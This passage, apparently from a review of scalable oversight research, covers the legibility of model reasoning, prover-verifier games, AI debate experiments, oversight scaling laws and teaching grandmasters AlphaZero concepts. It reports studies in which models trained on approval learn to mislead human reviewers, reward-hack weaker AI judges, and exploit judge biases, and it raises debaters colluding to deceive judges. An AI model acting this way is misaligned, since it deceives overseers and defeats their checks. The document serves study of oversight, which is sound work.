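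The students' verdicts are also the main reason to accept models as substitutes for human readers. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement between students and models with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect, and found about 0.5 in the two conditions they went on to use. They call this high, but people and models could still often fall for different mistakes at that level of agreement.

### Are the mistakes just harder?

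A model that rarely fails will mostly fail on difficult questions, where anyone would struggle to find the mistake. DeepSeek-V3 got only 1.5 per cent of its MATH500 answers wrong, yet half of its verifiability score depends on those answers. Balanced verifiability partly accounts for difficulty by separating the answers that readers could judge unaided from those they couldn't. But this gives only two levels of difficulty, and within each level a strong model's mistakes could still be harder to find than a weak model's. A better test would compare how different models justify the same wrong answer to the same question.

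Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, partly avoid the problem by looking at correct reasoning. They studied legibility, which is how easily a weaker reader can follow and use a piece of reasoning. Twelve openly available models wrote out their reasoning on 7,033 problems in mathematics, graduate-level science and logic, producing 84,396 traces (records of a model's working). The researchers then did the following:

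1. They kept only the problems that all the large models had solved.
2. They cut each trace off after the third sentence, the sixth, the ninth and so on.
3. They gave each partial trace to two much smaller models, which had to finish the problem from there.
4. They averaged the small models' success rate over the whole length of the trace.

Suppose a small model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time after reading a quarter of one trace, 50 per cent after half, 70 per cent after three quarters and 90 per cent after all of it. The trace's usefulness is the average of these rates, 60 per cent. Another trace might give success rates of 10, 10, 30 and 90 per cent, for an average of 35. Both traces lead to the right answer, but the second gives the small model little help until near the end.

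The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81 per cent of the problems but ranked second to last for usefulness. OpenReasoning-32B solved 58 per cent and ranked second for usefulness. Across the study, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.39. Mistakes that are harder to spot cannot explain this, because all the compared traces were correct.

The relationship is less certain than it looks from that figure. Roytburg and colleagues give a confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.36, which is far too narrow to reflect the uncertainty from having only 12 models. The models' rankings by overall accuracy and overall usefulness have a correlation of only about −0.17. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 came third and fourth for accuracy, with 70 per cent each, but first and third for usefulness.

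The correlation between accuracy and usefulness barely changed, at −0.37, when the researchers controlled for the length of the traces. Length could have distorted the correlation because longer traces were generally more useful (a correlation of 0.68). The researchers also stopped each model after 8,192 tokens (fragments of text), which may have kept wordier models from reaching some correct answers. Those models would then look both less accurate and more useful.

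A strong model may leave out steps that it does not need but a weaker reader does. Its training may not discourage this. Roytburg and colleagues scored reasoning traces with three reward models, which developers use during training to rate a model's output, and found almost no relationship between a trace's score and its usefulness.

The researchers also had small models judge whether traces were correct, because a model that can continue a piece of reasoning may still miss a mistake in it. In mathematics, large models with more useful traces were also easier to check, and a small model that reported a mistake in those traces was more likely to be right (a correlation of about 0.9). In logic, useful traces led to fewer false alarms but did not help the small models find more of the mistakes. In science, usefulness made no reliable difference once the researchers allowed for trace length,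 probably because a small model that doesn't know the relevant facts cannot recover them from the reasoning.

No people took part in this study, and people might rank the traces differently. Kimi-K2-Thinking produced the most useful traces for small models, but its traces were also among the most repetitive, and a human reader might lose patience with thousands of repetitive tokens. People often can't read the full reasoning of leading commercial models because the companies show only a summary. Roytburg and colleagues left those models out for that reason.

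### Training on approval

The best evidence that training can make mistakes more convincing to people comes from an earlier experiment. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Usually a separate automated system predicts the ratings, because asking people to rate every answer would be too slow.

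The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They rewarded the answers using two systems based on human judgements. They imitated a hurried reviewer of the programs by rewarding any that passed the two simplest tests. They then gave 35 freelancers three minutes to judge each answer, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
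|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about passages | Judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about passages | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. Training also hardly improved the models' accuracy. In the first case, reviewers misjudged 58.5 per cent of all answers after training, which is worse than chance.

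The reviewers' comments and the answers themselves suggest how this happened. Before training, a model's argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, and reviewers noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its programs also became more tangled, so reviewers gave up following the code and relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. Reviewers spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

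The training reward seems to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. Training on approval barely changed the models' ability, so the experiment reveals little about capability gaps themselves, but it does show that a model can become harder to check without getting better at the task. Reviewers might have caught more mistakes with more time, though people who use chatbots are often in a hurry too.

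### What legible reasoning costs

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way on grade-school mathematics. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution were slower and less accurate than they had been with solutions the model wrote before this training.

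Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this with a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover plays two roles. As a helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. As a sneaky prover, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

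The verifier then trains on the new tricks, and the game continues. To succeed, the helpful prover has to write solutions that a weak reader can reliably distinguish from clever fakes. People also checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the untrained model's and more often correct. But the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover solved about 60 per cent of problems and the model trained only for correctness about 80 per cent.

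The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak, unclear provers. When the two had equal computing power, the prover was accurate but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier cannot check the work, while an equal one is too easy for the sneaky prover to predict. However, they could not rule out poor training settings as the cause.

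Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the prover's work between two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers. A translator rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. If the solver's answer is wrong, the translator loses reward for making it convincing.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
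| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The comparison with the ordinary game probably makes the new method look better than it is. Kim and Lee admit that their version of the ordinary game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of its poor result. They also used small, old models. The translated solutions were shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

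### Better wording and better information

Rewriting a justification takes fewer resources than training a new model. Zhu and colleagues tried several rewriting methods with three small models, keeping the final answer the same. The table gives the lowest and highest changes in balanced verifiability across the three models and two question sets of each type.

| Change to the justification | Mathematics | Factual questions |
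|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.037 |
| More precise, formal wording | −0.040 to +0.028 | −0.011 to +0.029 |
| Shorter, without repetition | −0.080 to +0.020 | −0.011 to +0.043 |
| Comparison with the model's other attempts | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Notes from a stronger model that checked each claim | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Changing only the style did not reliably help. Shortening the justifications made grade-school mathematics answers harder to judge for all three models, perhaps because the repetition had contained clues to mistakes. Zhu and colleagues also reworded the answers in which a model had least confidence to sound less certain. This usually added less than 0.02, and hedging every answer worked about as well, because a model's confidence was often a poor guide to whether its answer was wrong.

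The successful methods gave readers new information. In mathematics, a model compared its solution with several other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This helps because calculation mistakes tend to vary between attempts. A model with a false belief about history may repeat it every time, which would explain why comparing attempts did not work reliably for factual questions. Results on those questions improved when Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim and marked the ones that were false or that it could not confirm.

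However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much stronger than the models it was checking. An overseer with access to a stronger model could ask it the question directly, and an overseer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use as a checker. Comparing a model's own attempts does not require a stronger model, but Zhu and colleagues tried it only on small models. A second model could also argue against the answer, as in debate.

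### Experts who have to explain themselves

The legibility tax has a counterpart among human experts. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), argues that requiring experts to justify themselves to the public can make them worse at their work. His argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot grasp many of the experts' real reasons.
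3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can grasp.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The second step matters most. Some expert reasons are fully explicit but take years of training to assess, such as a climate scientist's reasons for preferring one computer model to another. Others are hard to put into words. An experienced paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is seriously ill, from a combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact that she could not fully describe.

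Nguyen distinguishes three ways experts might respond. They may act as before and invent reasons for the public, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill had already warned about. They may limit themselves to actions they can defend publicly, but still use their own judgement to choose among them. Or they may start to base their decisions on the public reasons. Members of the US Congress once accused the National Endowment for the Arts of misusing its funds, citing poor box-office returns from plays it had supported. The endowment could have replied that a play was daring or original, but Congress could not have told a sincere judgement of that kind from favouritism. An endowment under this pressure might rule out plays that were sure to lose money, or start choosing plays for their ticket sales.

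Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption that trust would leave hidden. He thinks people need both trust and transparency, and have to decide in each case which to give up. Scrutiny is most worthwhile when experts are likely to be corrupt and the people checking them are careful. It does the most harm when skilled, honest experts answer to people who are careless or know nothing about the subject.

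His examples mostly concern simple public measures such as ticket sales, and they don't estimate how much expertise people lose. Kirchner and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring such a loss, although it tested a model on school mathematics. Their prover had to satisfy a much weaker verifier, and it solved fewer problems than a model with no verifier to satisfy. The prover resembles an expert who limits herself to what she can defend.

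Kim and Lee's method is more like letting experts decide freely and then having someone else write the public justification. Nguyen would worry that the justification might be invented. That risk matters less in mathematics, because a valid proof supports the answer however the solver found it. The paediatrician's impression of a sick baby may have no equivalent of a proof, in which case a translator could produce only a plausible story.

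## Non-experts judging debates between stronger models

A person who cannot find the mistake in a model's reasoning might find it with help from a second model that is trying to expose one. This idea, called debate, is among the best-known proposals for scalable oversight, in which weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Automatic tests miss much of what makes such a project good, so a person has to judge it, and developers train the system on that person's verdicts. If the person rewards convincing mistakes, the system will learn to make them, as Wen and colleagues' models did.

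Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with four steps:

1. Two AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and both train on the result.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether Bob is right about the passport, rather than compare everything about the two places. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a move is good, but can count the score after two strong players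 have finished the game from there.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and his co-authors show how this could work for counting the prime numbers below some limit, a question far too large for the judge. For example, Alice might say there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. She then divides her count for that half in the same way, and so on.

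| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 up to 7, and 3 from 8 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 up to 11, and 2 from 12 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 13, and 1 from 14 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, and 15 is |

The judge only has to check whether 15 is prime. If Alice's total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, so she cannot hide the error by splitting the list. Even with a million numbers, it would take only about 20 halvings to narrow the dispute to a single number.

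Irving and colleagues describe the judge's reach in terms from the theory of computation. A judge working alone can answer questions in the class P, those that take a reasonable amount of time. If one system proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the judge can settle questions in NP, whose answers are easy to verify. An opponent adds another layer, because Alice now wins only if she can make a statement *x* that survives every possible reply *y*:

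there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge accepts *x*

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

This result assumes that both debaters always find their best move. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is false. If the range is too large for him to count, he may know that her total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error. He then has to guess, and if he picks a half that she counted correctly, she can defend it at every further split and win. Any argument with one false step among thousands poses the same problem, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

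*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a later theoretical paper, describes protocols meant to limit the damage, in which the side arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher payoff even when its computing time is limited. The proofs assume idealised judges who follow the rules, and Irving and colleagues themselves say that experiments must test whether debate works with people.

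Proponents of debate rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested a similar claim on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They first established which side each of four models consistently took, then had the models argue for and against that side, with a weaker model as judge. The models won more often when they argued for their own side. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those for the opposite side higher, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards these qualities could therefore favour the less sincere debater. The debater who spoke second also had an unfair advantage, so many experiments have both sides write at once.

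### Debates about a hidden text

Early experiments created a gap by hiding information from the judge. Irving and colleagues used as their judge a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels, which two debaters revealed one at a time. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. In later experiments, debaters read a long story and quoted from it to a judge who could not see it.

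Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge. It reports that judges are less accurate in consultancy than in debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

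This comparison makes debate look better than it is, since a chatbot that is usually right would rarely have to defend a wrong answer. Some researchers therefore use open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers. Hiding the text from judges also favors debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage over consultancy shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves, which suggests that debaters had helped partly by fetching evidence. It also notes that a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found smaller gains on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem.

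When debaters can read a text that the judge can't, the judge lacks information, and an opposing debater can supply it with one accurate quotation. A judge who can see all the material but can't follow the reasoning needs a different kind of help.

### 507 people judging Claude Opus 4.5

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. They did not hide any text from the judges. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable.

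The researchers recruited English speakers online and analysed answers from 507 of them. Each person first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half held the false belief, which made the false statement more tempting. All participants then chose between the two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The same model acted as the consultant.

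| Format | Judgements | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate led 19 of the 92 people to switch from a false statement to the true one, and only 4 to do the reverse. In consultancy, 16 people switched to the true statement and 18 switched away from it. Yet consultancy raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 in debate.

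With two options, guessing would be right half the time. The debate group started below that, probably because so many of its members held a belief that favoured the wrong answer. They finished at 57.6 per cent, which is not reliably different from 50 in a group of 92. The final nine-point difference between debate and consultancy could also easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that debate can undo a misleading first impression, but weak evidence that it makes people more accurate than guessing.

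It did not fully undo the impression either. Among people with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Among people with the true belief, it rose from 62 to 70 per cent.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. People in the condition that tested this answered one question before the debate and a different one after it. Their final score of 58.4 per cent was not significantly above chance. It was close to the score of people who answered the debated question, but with groups this small, it is hard to rule out a true difference of more than ten points in either direction.

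Voting gave the best results, though nobody in these groups actually voted. The researchers formed them afterwards from people in three of the experiments who had read the same debate. Across those experiments, about 59 per cent of people were right after the debate. If three such people make independent errors, the chance that at least two are right is:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is about 63 per cent when *p* is 0.59

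The actual accuracy of majority votes was 62.5 per cent, so the gain over single judges is about what simple arithmetic predicts. Discussing a debate for three to ten minutes did not improve groups' accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Before the discussion, judges' confidence still helped predict whether they were right. They were right 61 per cent of the time overall, and 74 per cent of the time when their confidence was at least 75. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for further review.

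These judges differed from Claude mostly in what they knew. Someone who learns that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 can immediately see which statement about supersonic flights is more likely to be true. The researchers acknowledge that specialised content made their questions hard, and that answering them did not require long chains of reasoning. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

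### Weaker models as judges

Using AI systems as judges would make oversight far cheaper, but in the same study they gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Most of these models had already learned many of the facts, so they had less room to improve than people did.

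To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told models to hold a true or false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9, while three other commercial models barely changed. Some AI judges did correct themselves, so the paper's title is too sweeping. Instructions are also a poor substitute for beliefs, because a model may stick to a false statement only because it was told to play someone who believes it.

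### Judges who cannot do the task

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that hiding information from a judge is a poor substitute for a gap in ability, because the judge may be unable to reason through a sophisticated lie. They used 620 expert-level test questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Two much weaker models acted as judges and, working alone, answered about 20 per cent of the questions correctly.

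| How the judge decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading two consultants who did not interact | 57.0% |
| After the two models tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

The large apparent benefit of debate came from narrowing the judge's choice to two answers. On average, the arguments did not raise judges' accuracy above the 50 per cent they would have scored by picking between those answers at random. Judges did better when they read two separate explanations instead of a debate.

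Jiang and his co-authors prefer the method in the last row, which has the models look for the crux of their disagreement and lets either one change its answer. The models usually agreed within five turns. The judge then accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it added almost no judgment of its own. Always following the stronger model would have scored 64.6 per cent. The researchers also assume that both models are trying to find the truth, which is what an overseer most needs to check.

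Elasky and colleagues had better results with debate on programming and logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge who could see the whole problem decided whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with open consultancy and scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge who accepts everything does badly.

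| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

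The size of the gap does not explain which pairs benefited, since the first two pairs have almost the same gap but only one of them gained. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs that did not gain, judges checked less once a critic had spoken and treated its objection as one more opinion. With only five pairs, this pattern is plausible but not established.

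Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. A critic of a program can name an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that one input, just as the judge of the prime-number dispute only has to check 15. In graduate chemistry, a critic may not be able to point to anything so easy to check, which could be why debate failed in Jiang's experiment. In Elasky's experiment, a single independent critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

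### Training with a critic

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, but most experiments only test models that are already trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary method, the judge read a solution and decided whether to reward it, without seeing the correct answer. In the debate version, where the judge didn't see the correct answer either, the model being trained also learned to criticise solutions, and earned a reward as a critic when the judge rejected them.

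Under the ordinary method, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a failure called reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers who lack the true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

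The critic could also cheat. In early trials its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems alone, so it was not much weaker than the model it supervised.

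### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap widens. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and give each player an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the system's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is:

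1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24 per cent of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9 per cent of the time.

A model's general ability may differ from its skill at a particular game. The researchers assume that skill stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises steadily, and levels off once it plays perfectly, as happens in noughts and crosses. Rules that favour the overseer can also offset part of the gap.

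In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer, each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill, and the rules give the overseer either no advantage or a 300-point advantage.

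| Number of steps | Success with no advantage | Success with a 300-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% |
| 3 | 3% | 38% |

Dividing the gap into smaller steps makes each step safer but creates more steps that can fail. In this example, this helps only if the overseer starts with an advantage, and even then only up to a point.

Engels and colleagues used ratings from real matches between language models to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general capability. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for a party game in which players look for a hidden deceiver, 10.0 per cent for finding faults planted in programs, and 9.4 per cent for a simulated contest between an AI system and its monitor. All four figures fall as the gap grows.

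Debate did best because stronger judges won more often, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. But a judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, which is not true of the other games. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also object in *Confirmation bias* that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. If so, we can learn little from the result about questions that no available judge can answer. Engels and his co-authors warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

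### Overseers who expect the model to be right

In most debate experiments, the judge does not know which answer the model would give if asked directly. Real overseers will often know or be able to guess, and they may also have learned that the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied how this affects people's checking, especially whether it leads to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

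In the study, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and knew that it was usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the participants also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

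People with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, and people without it 74 per cent. Accepting every answer unread would have scored 75 per cent. On average, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and his co-authors suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims, whether or not that support bore on the conclusion. In the example about crying at a funeral, a participant could confirm several words of a Lojban translation without checking the word that determines the answer.

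Confirmation bias may not be the only cause. A layperson researching a difficult point of law may find mostly pages that seem to support the wrong answer, and would then become more confident in it even without any bias. Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and also scored 73 per cent, but the group was too small to show whether they did better on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

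An earlier experiment by the same team tried a simple form of debate as a remedy. 192 people each discussed four questions with an older OpenAI model, which had answered three of them correctly beforehand. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. Overall accuracy after the conversations was 71 per cent, below the model's 75 per cent alone. Reading both arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy, but it did help on the questions the model had got wrong, a comparison the researchers had not planned.

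People answered only 72 of those 192 questions correctly. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40 others, people caught contradictions in its replies, pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions, or did both. A more capable model may produce fewer contradictions for an overseer to catch.

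## Grandmasters and mathematicians learning from superhuman systems

The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers would have done at least as well by accepting all of them, but other people have learned a lot from systems that outperform them. Some of the world's best chess players learned ideas from a program stronger than any human, and in 2026 mathematicians checked, explained and improved on results that AI systems had found.

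### Chess lessons without words

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Players usually learn from such programs by asking for the best move in a position, which doesn't show them the idea behind it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for the ideas inside AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title.

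AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search procedure, which plays out possible continuations. The researchers represented a concept as a set of weights on the network's internal activity. They found candidates as follows:

1. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.
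2. For each position, they recorded the network's activity along the continuation AlphaZero liked best and along some inferior ones.
3. They looked for weights that scored the best continuation higher than the inferior ones at every step, while keeping most of the weights at zero.
4. They collected other positions where the same weights again favoured AlphaZero's choice, and used these as puzzles for teaching the concept.

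The network's layers had up to 16,384 units, but suppose there were only three. After the first move of the best continuation, their activity is 2, 5 and 1, compared with 2, 3 and 4 in an inferior one. After the second move, it is 1, 6 and 3, compared with 4, 5 and 3. Giving the middle unit a weight of 1 and the others 0 scores the best continuation higher both times (5 to 3, then 6 to 5), so the middle unit may represent something AlphaZero was aiming for.

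Many candidate concepts were of little use, because they captured ideas that players already know or applied to only one position. To find which concepts a weaker player could learn, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, training it on some of a concept's puzzles and testing it on others. Before training, the student chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's puzzles. Students trained on a concept's puzzles improved faster on that concept than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

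The researchers therefore did not have to guess what a weaker player would find hard, which tutors and language models judge poorly. But a weaker network is only a substitute for a person, and the language models used in place of patients poorly predicted what real people found difficult.

A second test removed concepts that were probably not new to people. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's weights from patterns in the network's activity, separately using patterns from human games and patterns from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates. Because the test measures only what appears in human games, it may keep a concept that players already understand but rarely reach a position to use.

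Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without names or explanations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson | Change in percentage points |
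|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but the scores it reports make it 9.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 and retreated to e3 only after Black attacked it with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, though the detour looks like a wasted move. AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

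Chess positions work well for teaching because the board is available to both sides, as the postcards were to the New Yorkers and novices, so nobody has to put an unnamed idea into words. Schut and colleagues also avoided having a language model describe the concept. Its description could have been convincing but wrong.

### Did the players learn the concepts?

The players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after the lesson. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two, and with that much variation the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, whereas the reported error would make it about seven times. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but with four players the evidence is thin, and the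 researchers call the study a proof of concept.

Practice is a more serious alternative explanation. By the final test, each player had seen at least a dozen puzzles in which the natural move was often wrong, and may have started looking for more unusual moves. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, though they think players at this level always look for such moves. They could have tested the effect of practice by giving some players lessons on unrelated positions, a comparison they made with the weaker network but do not report for the grandmasters. In the network, training on one concept also improved play in random positions, so part of what a lesson teaches may be general.

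The players may also have chosen AlphaZero's moves for different reasons than AlphaZero did. The researchers struggled to put the concepts into words, and they concede that it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common, so nobody can check a grandmaster's account of a concept against a correct one. In the tangram experiment, one pair matched a card correctly although one of them saw a monk and the other a machine gun. A player and AlphaZero could likewise agree on a move for different reasons.

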